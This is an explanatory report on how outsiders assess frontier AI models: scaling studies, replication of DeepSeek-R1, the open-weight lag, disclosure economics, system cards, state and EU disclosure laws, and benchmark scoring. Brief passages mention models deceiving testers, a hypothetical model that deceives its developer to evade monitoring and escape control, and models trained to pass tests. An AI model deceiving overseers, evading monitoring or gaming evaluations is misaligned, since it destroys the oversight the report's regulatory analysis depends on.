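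The 80–90% figure describes how the frontier moved over two years, not the difference between rival companies' models. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, developer effects 14%, and model effects 47%. Among major developers' models, compute explained 45%.

The result also depends on which models the equation is fitted to. Mertens and colleagues report a version fitted to 61 of the larger models from major developers, in which ten times the compute adds only 0.47. At that rate, 5,000 times the compute would add 1.7 instead of 2.9, and shared progress would be worth a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. This version uses far less data, but its models are closer to the frontier. Compute still matters most, but by a smaller margin, and the larger role of shared progress favors the counterview.

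The efficiency figures for small models can also overstate the savings. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the smallest major-developer model to reach a score of 15%, used a fiftieth of the compute of the first major-developer model to do so. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining what was left on the larger model's outputs. The equation counts only the retraining. The larger model had taken more compute than the first model to reach 15%, so anyone starting from scratch would have saved no compute.

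### What the study leaves out

Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on how much compute these models use when answering. When the only ten reasoning models in the data were included, the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress fell, but scale was still the largest factor. Reasoning models have since become the norm, and every model in the study is at least 20 months old.

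Many of the 809 models also share a base model. Most come from a public leaderboard of open-weight models, where 770 entries were versions of 211 base models. For leading closed models, the companies had not published the number of weights or the amount of training data, so the study used outside estimates.

The study puts GPT-4.5's training compute at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released four months later, took an eighth as much, 5 × 10^26, and calls even that figure speculative. If GPT-4.5 had used the same amount as Grok 4, compute would have added 2.2 instead of 2.9, which would still be the largest contribution. Nobody outside OpenAI can say which number is closer. Anyone who cites the study to argue that secrets matter little is therefore relying on guesses about things the companies keep secret.

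The study's estimates are least precise for the companies that people most suspect of having secrets. It estimates that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers, but the 95% range runs from roughly a fifth as efficiently to more than 500 times as efficiently. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are nearly as imprecise.

Some secrets would not show up as a developer effect. Engineers training one model on tens of thousands of chips have to keep the run going when chips fail, which happens every day at that scale. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B. A company that has learned to handle these failures can use more compute than one that hasn't, and the result then appears in the equation as an effect of compute.

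### DeepSeek-R1 and the attempts to repeat it

Reasoning models, which the study had to leave out, are a natural test of how quickly others can work out a new method. OpenAI introduced the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024. The company said it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, but gave almost no details. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, along with its weights and a paper on how it had trained the model.

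The basic method is simple enough to describe in a paragraph. DeepSeek started with the base version of V3, its earlier model, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt earned a reward, mainly for a correct answer. The training then compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

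Suppose the model makes 16 attempts, of which four succeed and earn 1 point each. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to reason.

With this method alone, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained it again on about 800,000 selected answers, and ended with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief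 research officer, who had no obvious reason to flatter a competitor, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

DeepSeek did not publish its training data or code, and others soon found that the paper was not quite enough to reproduce its results. DeepSeek had reported that reinforcement learning took a smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, to 47% on the AIME. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a group from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, report that they applied the published method to the same model and got 30%. They then made four changes, which raised the score to 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One change was to drop problems that the model always solved or always failed. Every attempt at such a problem earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

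The group published its changes, code and data in March 2025, two months after R1. In this case, the details missing from the R1 paper accounted for 17 points on a hard exam, and a well-equipped team could find substitutes for them in about two months. A team without ByteDance's engineers and chips might have stayed at 30%.

Some projects disclose much more. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did much the same with Apertus in September 2025. Researchers in the Marin project, which began at Stanford, post their experiments publicly before running them, so the failures are on record too. These projects show that people outside the leading companies understand the whole process, at least at a modest scale. Apertus has 70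 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so by the six-operations rule, its training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eightieth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Grok 4's maker, xAI, is a good argument for the counterview. The company, now part of SpaceX, was founded only in 2023. Two years later, Grok 4 scored 145.8 in Epoch AI's index of overall capability, between OpenAI's o3 at 144.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 146.1. A newcomer probably could not have done this if the established companies had depended on a secret that took many years to discover. But xAI's founders included researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so they did not have to learn everything from published papers.

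### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and looks back to the last time the best closed models were no better, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the lag is six months.

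The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of hacking ability and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older.

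| Published | Ability | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, 2023–2025 | 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1–5.3) | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

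The October 2026 figure, for Zhipu's next release, GLM-5.3, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The table does not show that the gap is widening, because Epoch AI changed its method between the first two measurements and the later rows cover different abilities. AISI, which used similar tests throughout, found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. In December 2026, AISI judged in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the gap had broadly held since July.

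Epoch AI thinks its general figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, and their developers may tune more to public ones. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, sees a motive for this tuning, since Chinese developers want to be seen as always close behind the leaders. He names two unusual tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, on which open-weight models were very far behind. But he considers them strong models and thinks it would be naive to attribute their success to benchmark scores alone.

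Part of the extra gap on private tests may come from how testers run the models. To keep their questions secret from the developer, testers may run the model through another hosting company, where a faulty setup can lower the score. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open-weight models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated what those models could do.

Epoch AI's other reservation matters more for claims about unreleased models. The index includes only models with enough public test results, and closed companies don't always release their best ones. If a company has been using a stronger model internally for three months, a measured lag of four months behind its released model may mean a lag of seven months or more behind the internal one.

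### Copying answers instead of methods

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less money. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute matters as much as Mertens and colleagues found, these companies should be further behind. One explanation is that they understand the methods very well. Another is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another.

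Distillation can pass on an ability without revealing how the first developer created it. In early 2025 Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, in *s1*, collected a Google reasoning model's reasoning and answers to 1,000 difficult questions and trained Qwen2.5-32B on the results. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost less than $30 to rent. The new model beat an early version of o1 on competition mathematics. The researchers achieved this without learning how Google had trained its model.

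DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B with training the same model on R1's answers. Reinforcement learning took it to 47% on the AIME, a math exam, while training on R1's answers took it to 72.6%. For a small developer, copying a strong model's answers was cheaper and gave better results than applying the method that had produced the strong model.

How much the Chinese companies depend on distillation is disputed, and the most detailed accusations come from their competitors. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Outsiders can't check these numbers, and even accurate numbers wouldn't show how much the companies' models improved as a result. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital takes a middle position in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It credits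 Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong base models, but thinks distillation spares them much of the expensive final work needed to reach the frontier.

Lambert thinks people make too much of distillation and overlook a different shortcut. Reinforcement learning needs training environments, which are practice tasks with software that scores the attempts. Leading American companies pay suppliers enormous sums for new environments, and the companies following them buy the same ones later for much less. Like distillation, this lets a follower gain an ability without working out how to produce it.

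Kimi K3's hacking results fit the view that copying other models matters. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together in July 2026 and published the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model was ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, or training on another model's outputs, as a possible reason. Closed models often refuse to write such attacks, so a developer who relied on distillation would have few examples to copy. This is only a guess, and a lack of suitable training environments would explain the result equally well.

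The lag therefore measures how quickly abilities spread, not how quickly understanding does. The distinction matters most for unreleased models, because a competitor can't distil a model it can't query. The lag behind models that anyone can pay to use may be a poor guide to how long it would take to match an unreleased one.

### What companies keep to themselves

The companies act as though they have something to protect. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method out of the technical report, citing competition as one of the reasons. In April 2025, current and former researchers at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had published the transformer, told the *Financial Times* that the lab was holding back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. If they were right, someone who has read everything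 Google DeepMind has published may still be half a year behind its staff.

Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and took up only a few lines of code. He was asking for government help against industrial spies, which gave him a reason to name a high figure. But the claim is plausible. Mertens and colleagues found 41-fold differences in efficiency between models from the same company, and on a training run that costs billions of dollars, even a twofold improvement would be worth far more than $100 million. A secret that fits in a few lines is also easy for an employee to take to a new employer, so even a very valuable one may not stay secret for long.

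Much of what engineers know never gets written down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied how British laboratories learned to build a new type of laser that a Canadian laboratory had described in print. He found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one, and some of those people couldn't say which details mattered. In the interview in which he dismissed secrecy, Liang Wenfeng similarly described DeepSeek's lasting advantage as the know-how its staff had built up.

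Meta's recent history suggests that this applies to AI too. Meta had plenty of chips and money, and had trained one of the best open-weight models of 2024. Yet in May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had postponed Behemoth, the largest model in its next series, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta then hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on very generous terms, and within a year it had nearly caught up. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, at 155.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released a month earlier, at 156.1. The new staff may not explain all of the improvement, since Meta was also spending more on compute by then, but published methods and a large budget had not been enough in 2025.

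Companies could still have secrets that put them months ahead, but it is harder to find evidence of one that has kept competitors from catching up for years.

### From knowing the methods to predicting a model

Even complete knowledge of the methods would leave an outsider unsure about any particular model. With their coefficients, the equation of Mertens and colleagues predicts a score of about 15% for Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and about 90% for GPT-4.5, which scored 85%. If the equation predicts 50% for a model from one of the major developers, the 41-fold spread in efficiency means that roughly one such model in ten would score below 35%, and another one in ten above 65%. These figures are for a standard exam and treat the training compute as known. An outsider judging an unreleased model usually has to guess the compute too, and may want to know about an ability that no earlier model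 had.

Hacking was close to being such an ability in April 2026. Two models from that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing. Someone who knew the published methods could have said that Anthropic's claims for Mythos were possible, but could not have predicted from those methods that the jump would come that spring or how large it would be. As late as July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat it.

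In September, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic researchers reported that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks without human help (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Anthropic has an interest in how people see a competitor, but anyone could download the model and test it themselves. Epoch AI tested it on Firefox, the browser in Anthropic's disputed test, by giving it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

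These results make it much harder to argue that Anthropic made up the ability, though they do not confirm the success rate it reported for Mythos. They also came about half a year after the announcement, long after companies and governments had to decide how seriously to take it.

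## What companies disclose, by choice and by law

Outsiders could have judged Anthropic's claims about Mythos much sooner if the company had published the attacks the model wrote, but criminals could then have used them. Companies weigh drawbacks like this whenever they decide what to publish. Economists have studied when sellers reveal what they know without being legally required to, and their results help explain why AI companies publish some things and withhold others.

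### When silence counts as bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, working separately, showed that if sellers can prove the quality of their products, nearly all of them will. Suppose the quality of firms' products is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every firm stayed silent, buyers would pay 50, the average. Any firm above 50 could earn more by proving its quality, so those firms disclose. Buyers then know that a silent firm is below 50, and they pay it only 25. Firms between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing too, so buyers cut their estimate for silent firms to 12.5. This continues until only the worst firm has no reason to disclose, so buyers are right to treat silence as a sign of the lowest quality.

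The result changes if disclosure is costly, as the economist Boyan Jovanovic showed in 1982. Suppose it costs 20, and let t be the quality at which a firm gains equally from disclosing and from staying silent. If it discloses, it earns t − 20. If it stays silent, it earns the average quality of the silent firms, which lie between 0 and t:

t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40

Only firms with quality above 40 disclose. Buyers pay 20 for any other firm's product. A firm with quality 39 doesn't disclose, because it would keep only 19 after paying 20 to prove its quality. The cut-off is twice the cost of disclosure, so no firm discloses if disclosure costs 50 or more.

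Disclosure usually harms an AI company mainly by helping its rivals. The harm can be greatest for the company with the best work, since competitors gain more from an excellent training method than from a mediocre one. If the harm grows faster than quality does, the best companies may be the ones that stay silent, and buyers can no longer treat silence as a sign of poor quality.

Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that firms could prove what they said. A company can let customers test a released model. But it can't easily prove that an unreleased one does the work of a junior researcher, or that the training data contained no test questions, so a company with a weaker model could make the same claims.

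A firm may also have no measurement to report. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, analysed this problem in 1985. Suppose disclosure is free but half the firms have never measured their quality, and buyers can't tell which. A firm with a bad result can then hide among the firms that have no result. The cut-off is the quality at which a firm would earn the same by disclosing as by joining the silent group:

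t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100), so t ≈ 41

The right-hand side is the average quality of the silent firms, which include all the untested firms and the tested ones below t. Firms that tested below 41 therefore disclose nothing, and buyers can't distinguish them from untested firms. Companies that would have to publish a bad result also have a reason not to run the test.

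George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, considers sellers who cannot prove how good their cars are. In a simple version, the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from zero upwards, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car could therefore be sold at a price that benefits both sides. But at any price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average car on offer is then worth p/2 to its owner and 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p and the market collapses.

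Customers can partly avoid this problem by trying a released model on their own work. But a trial won't show how thoroughly the company tested the model for dangerous behaviour or how well it protects the weights from theft. If customers can't compare companies on safety testing and security, a company that spends more on them can't charge more as a result, and competition pushes it to spend less.

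Companies may overstate what their AI can do to attract customers, investors and staff, or understate it to delay regulation or keep rivals from learning what is possible. Understating an ability can also save money, because several leading companies have promised stricter safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, and a test result just below the threshold postpones that expense. The same company may therefore want its model to look strong at programming and weak at designing pathogens.

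### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT scored 13 companies on what they publish about their flagship models (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The 100 indicators cover how each company built its model, the model itself, and how people use it. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

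The website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies were most secretive about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects society. Six companies, including OpenAI and Google, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and design. Ten disclosed none of the key facts about energy, carbon emissions or water. Most companies published test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

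The drop from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline, because the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators. The researchers added new topics and raised the standard for several old ones, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. They also scored four companies for the first time: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49.

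Companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to report on their own practices, and their reports revealed new information on about 17 indicators per company. In 2025, only 30% agreed, and the researchers had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic. Some of the lost points may therefore reflect unwillingness to submit a report rather than new secrecy about models, though the result is much the same for an outsider.

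Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published the training compute of its 2024 model (6 × 10^23 FLOP) but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documentation for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained. As of early December 2026, the researchers had not published a newer edition, so the index does not cover the past year.

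These scores suggest that buyers do not treat silence as proof of the worst, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. Customers keep paying OpenAI and Google because they can judge the models by using them, and few seem to care how many weights a model has. The companies that sell mainly to businesses scored much higher, and they earned around five times as many points as the others on the questions about data, labour and compute. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one.

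IBM's score shows that a company can document its work thoroughly and stay in business. But IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, so rivals gain less from reading about its methods. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the EU's AI Act. The average was 26.9 out of 42. The best score, 38, went to the larger version of Apertus, a Swiss model from outside the industry whose developers published their data and code. OpenAI's two open-weight models scored 31, among the ten best. OpenAI can evidently document a model fairly well, but it chooses to say less about its flagship.

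A high score on either scale means that a company has published the information, not that the information is true.

### System cards

The system card is usually a company's longest public account of a new model, and it can run past a hundred pages. It typically gives benchmark scores, describes tests of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, and reports how often the model deceived testers or complied with harmful requests. It also describes the safeguards and explains why the company considered the model safe enough to release. Companies include some unflattering results, such as Anthropic's 4.4% figure for Mythos against Firefox.

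System cards usually omit the size of a closed model, its training compute and most details of its training data. They also rarely include everything readers would need to rerun the company's tests, such as the full set of questions, the instructions and every failed attempt. When a test is missing, readers can't tell whether nobody thought of it or the result was bad. Comparing different companies' system cards partly helps. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that presents companies' reports as trading cards, lets readers see which safety evidence one developer supplies and another leaves out.

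Readers of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview found what looks like a simple mistake. A chart on page 97, captioned "Dishonesty rate", gave Mythos the highest score of all the models, 80.0%. The title and surrounding text suggested that the chart showed how often the models were honest, which would make Mythos the best of them instead of the worst. Two pages later, a chart of how often models invent facts seemed to have the same reversal. When one reader asked an older Claude model to look for problems in the document's charts, its top answer was the apparent error on page 97.

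The reader could spot this without access to Mythos because the caption contradicted the text around it. If Anthropic had made a mistake in the data behind the chart, and the caption and text had agreed, no reader could have found it. A long system card gives outsiders more chances to catch inconsistencies, but they still have to trust the company about the underlying results.

### What the law requires

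By December 2026, three American states had passed laws on frontier AI and the European Union had its own rules, but Congress had passed none. These are the main disclosure duties.

| Measure | Status | Published | Sent only to officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; a report on each new model, with summaries of risk assessments | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days |
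| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Summaries as in California; serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Obligations began in August 2025 | Summary of training data | Safety framework; detailed report on each model placed on the market; serious incidents |
| US federal law | No frontier disclosure law | None | None |

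The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. By the estimates given earlier, Llama 3.1 405B falls below the compute threshold, and Grok 4 used about five times that amount. The required reports do not include training compute, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company has exceeded the threshold.

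A large developer must publish a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Each time it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of those risks, give the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. It can do this in a system card. A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data.

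SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests. A developer must follow its own framework and summarise the assessments it carries out under it, but if the framework calls for few tests, the developer will have few results to report. This is Dye's problem again, and the law reduces it only by making the framework public, so that critics can object if it requires too little testing.

Companies may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. This is a much weaker deterrent than prospectus liability, which can cover honest mistakes. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly what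 Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter, when its revenue was about $17 billion. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written two days before the legislative session ended, lists how lawmakers had weakened the bill to placate opponents. They had lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They had also removed risk assessments for internally used models from the public documents. Companies now send only summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

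The public will not see individual incident reports either. The office will publish anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027. Even these totals can omit many worrying events, because companies do not have to report them. If a model escaped its developer's control and hurt nobody, the company would have to report it only in certain cases, such as when the model had deceived the company to get around its monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially increased catastrophic risk. It is not clear that SB 53 would have required Anthropic to tell California about the unauthorised access that it disclosed in its prospectus.

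New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that she signed the amendments in March 2026 and that they bring the act into line with California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies most of SB 53's wording but is stricter in places. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while SB 53 requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. California lets a company replace the quarterly summaries with another reasonable schedule it chooses, but in New York the regulator must agree to the change. The regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, can also write further rules, so developers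 may eventually have to do more than the act's text now requires.

Illinois is the third state with a law on AI transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

European Union law requires companies to give more information to regulators and less to the public than California's SB 53 does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, one of the topics on which the transparency index found companies most secretive. Makers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model they put on the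 market, but they promise to publish shortened versions only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks.

Several proposals in Congress would require disclosure, and some would also override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override them for three years. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), House committees had cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, including one that would require outside audits, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. In December, White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* still described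 Congress as seemingly unable to agree. If Congress does pass a law that overrides the states, the public could lose the reports that California now requires, depending on what replaces them.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

These laws apply most clearly to models that a company releases. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the laws treat internal deployment, a company's own use of its models. Staff often use versions with fewer safeguards than the public ones, and may let these models read private code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper compared SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU rules and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and found three kinds of gap.

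The first is unclear scope. The California and New York laws define deployment as making a model available to someone else, so a company has no duty to publish a report on a model it keeps inside the company. Both laws also require companies to review risks before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A company could let ten engineers use a new model for a month, then a hundred, then everyone, without it ever being clear when the duty began. The federal bill would ban companies from deploying models that had not complied with it, but the ban would not cover internal use because the bill defines deployment as release outside the company. European law probably covers internal use, because it mentions systems put into service for a company's "own use", but nobody has tested this reading yet.

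Assessments also go out of date. A company usually keeps each released version of a product stable for its customers, but it can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and builds into other systems throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, yet the company need not disclose anything new if it judges each change to be minor. The European code asks for a new assessment when a model's abilities change materially, which fits the problem better than a fixed timetable but still relies on the developer's judgment.

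The last gap Kwon and Casper identify is information that only the company has. Customers, researchers and journalists all notice things about a released model, but regulators get no such signals about an internal one. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and even weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. New York's requirement that large developers register helps with that, although a register of companies doesn't list their models. In Europe, a company owes the detailed report on a model only when it puts the model on the market. Until then, regulators mainly see the general framework and any serious incidents. Whistleblower protection, which SB 53 includes and the RAISE Act does not, helps only if somebody comes forward.

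California's quarterly summaries are the most direct attempt to close this gap, but people disagree about how much they achieve. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks while giving government bodies the power to verify what they say. Kwon and Casper find no independent way to verify what companies say. The text of the law fits Kwon and Casper's reading better. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but the law gives no official the specific power to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. Ziosi and colleagues themselves want California to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

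If officials can only read what a company sends them, their agreement adds little to the company's word, for the reason Goldman gave about experts who repeat each other. The summaries may still do some good. A company has to put its position in writing, so if an incident or a leak later contradicts it, the attorney general can compare the evidence with what the company wrote. But the public can't read the summaries, so it can't learn from them what a company's unreleased models can do.

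### Proposals for reporting internal use

Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without endorsing any one of them. Lawmakers could decide which models the rules cover by looking at how a model is used instead of what the company calls it. The duties would begin once staff relied on the model for important work, gave it access to sensitive systems, or ran it with reduced safeguards. This targets the risk well, but regulators would still depend on the company to report these uses. A threshold based on the total compute a model has used since training would be easier to check against records, but it would cover some harmless models that do a lot of routine work and miss dangerous ones that do very little.

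A company might also have to test a model again when it showed a new ability to deceive people or to work alone for long periods, or when staff gave it a new kind of task. Developers could train models to pass these tests, though, and regulators would have to keep revising the list of changes that trigger them. Another approach is to require companies to log every change and let officials inspect the logs.

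Kwon and Casper suggest adding the evaluation data and methods to California's confidential summaries. Officials could then notice when a conclusion did not follow from the results, as the reader of the Mythos system card noticed that a caption did not fit its chart. Companies would object that the data contain trade secrets and might leak, and a government office holding them would attract spies. But American regulators already handle similarly sensitive information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must show the Food and Drug Administration their trial plans before the trials begin. Hiring staff may be harder than protecting the data, since few people can interpret the results and AI companies pay them very well.

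Stronger penalties would make false reports riskier. Kwon and Casper mention fines that grow with a company's revenue, a ban on releasing new models until the company follows the rules on internal ones, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent what an internal system can do. Any of these would matter more to a large developer than a $1 million penalty, if someone discovered the false report.

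All this would take years to set up, and most of the information would still go only to officials. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that companies start by publishing the compute they used to train each model, which they already know. She notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has promised to be "extremely transparent", and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

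Publishing a model's training compute would replace the guesses behind current estimates for closed models such as GPT-4.5, and would show whether the model falls under SB 53. If companies published the figure when they finished training, and not only at release, outsiders would also learn that a large new model existed. Outsiders could compare the figure with the company's spending and its known chips, and a badly false figure would be hard to reconcile with both. The figure would not reveal what the model can do, however, and it would give rivals some information about how efficiently the company trains.

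## Benchmarks and tests of released models

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test its abilities by giving it tasks and checking the answers, instead of guessing from its training compute. Testers usually use benchmarks and report the result as a single score. That score depends on how they ran the model and graded its answers, as well as on the model itself. Changing either the setup or the grading can shift the score by more than the gap between rival models.

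### How testers arrive at a score

AI developers long used SWE-bench Verified as a standard test of programming ability. It has 500 problems taken from real open-source software. For each problem, the tester gives the model a bug report and a copy of the program from before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken. The model gets credit for a problem only if its code passes every test.

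The tester chooses the tools and the wording of the instructions. Models usually work inside a scaffold, software that lets them open files, run commands and try again. CodeSOTA's *Is SWE-bench Verified Contaminated?* reports that the same model scored 81% with a scaffold and 69% without one.

The number of attempts can matter even more. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

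1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. A company that counts any success in five attempts will therefore report a much higher score than one that allows a single attempt.

Reasoning models also tend to do better when they work for longer, which costs more. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 the top score on its Intelligence Index, 65, at the highest effort setting. At the next setting down, Fable scores 62, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in *AI #172*, wants companies to plot scores against tokens, cost or time, or at least state the budget behind each score.

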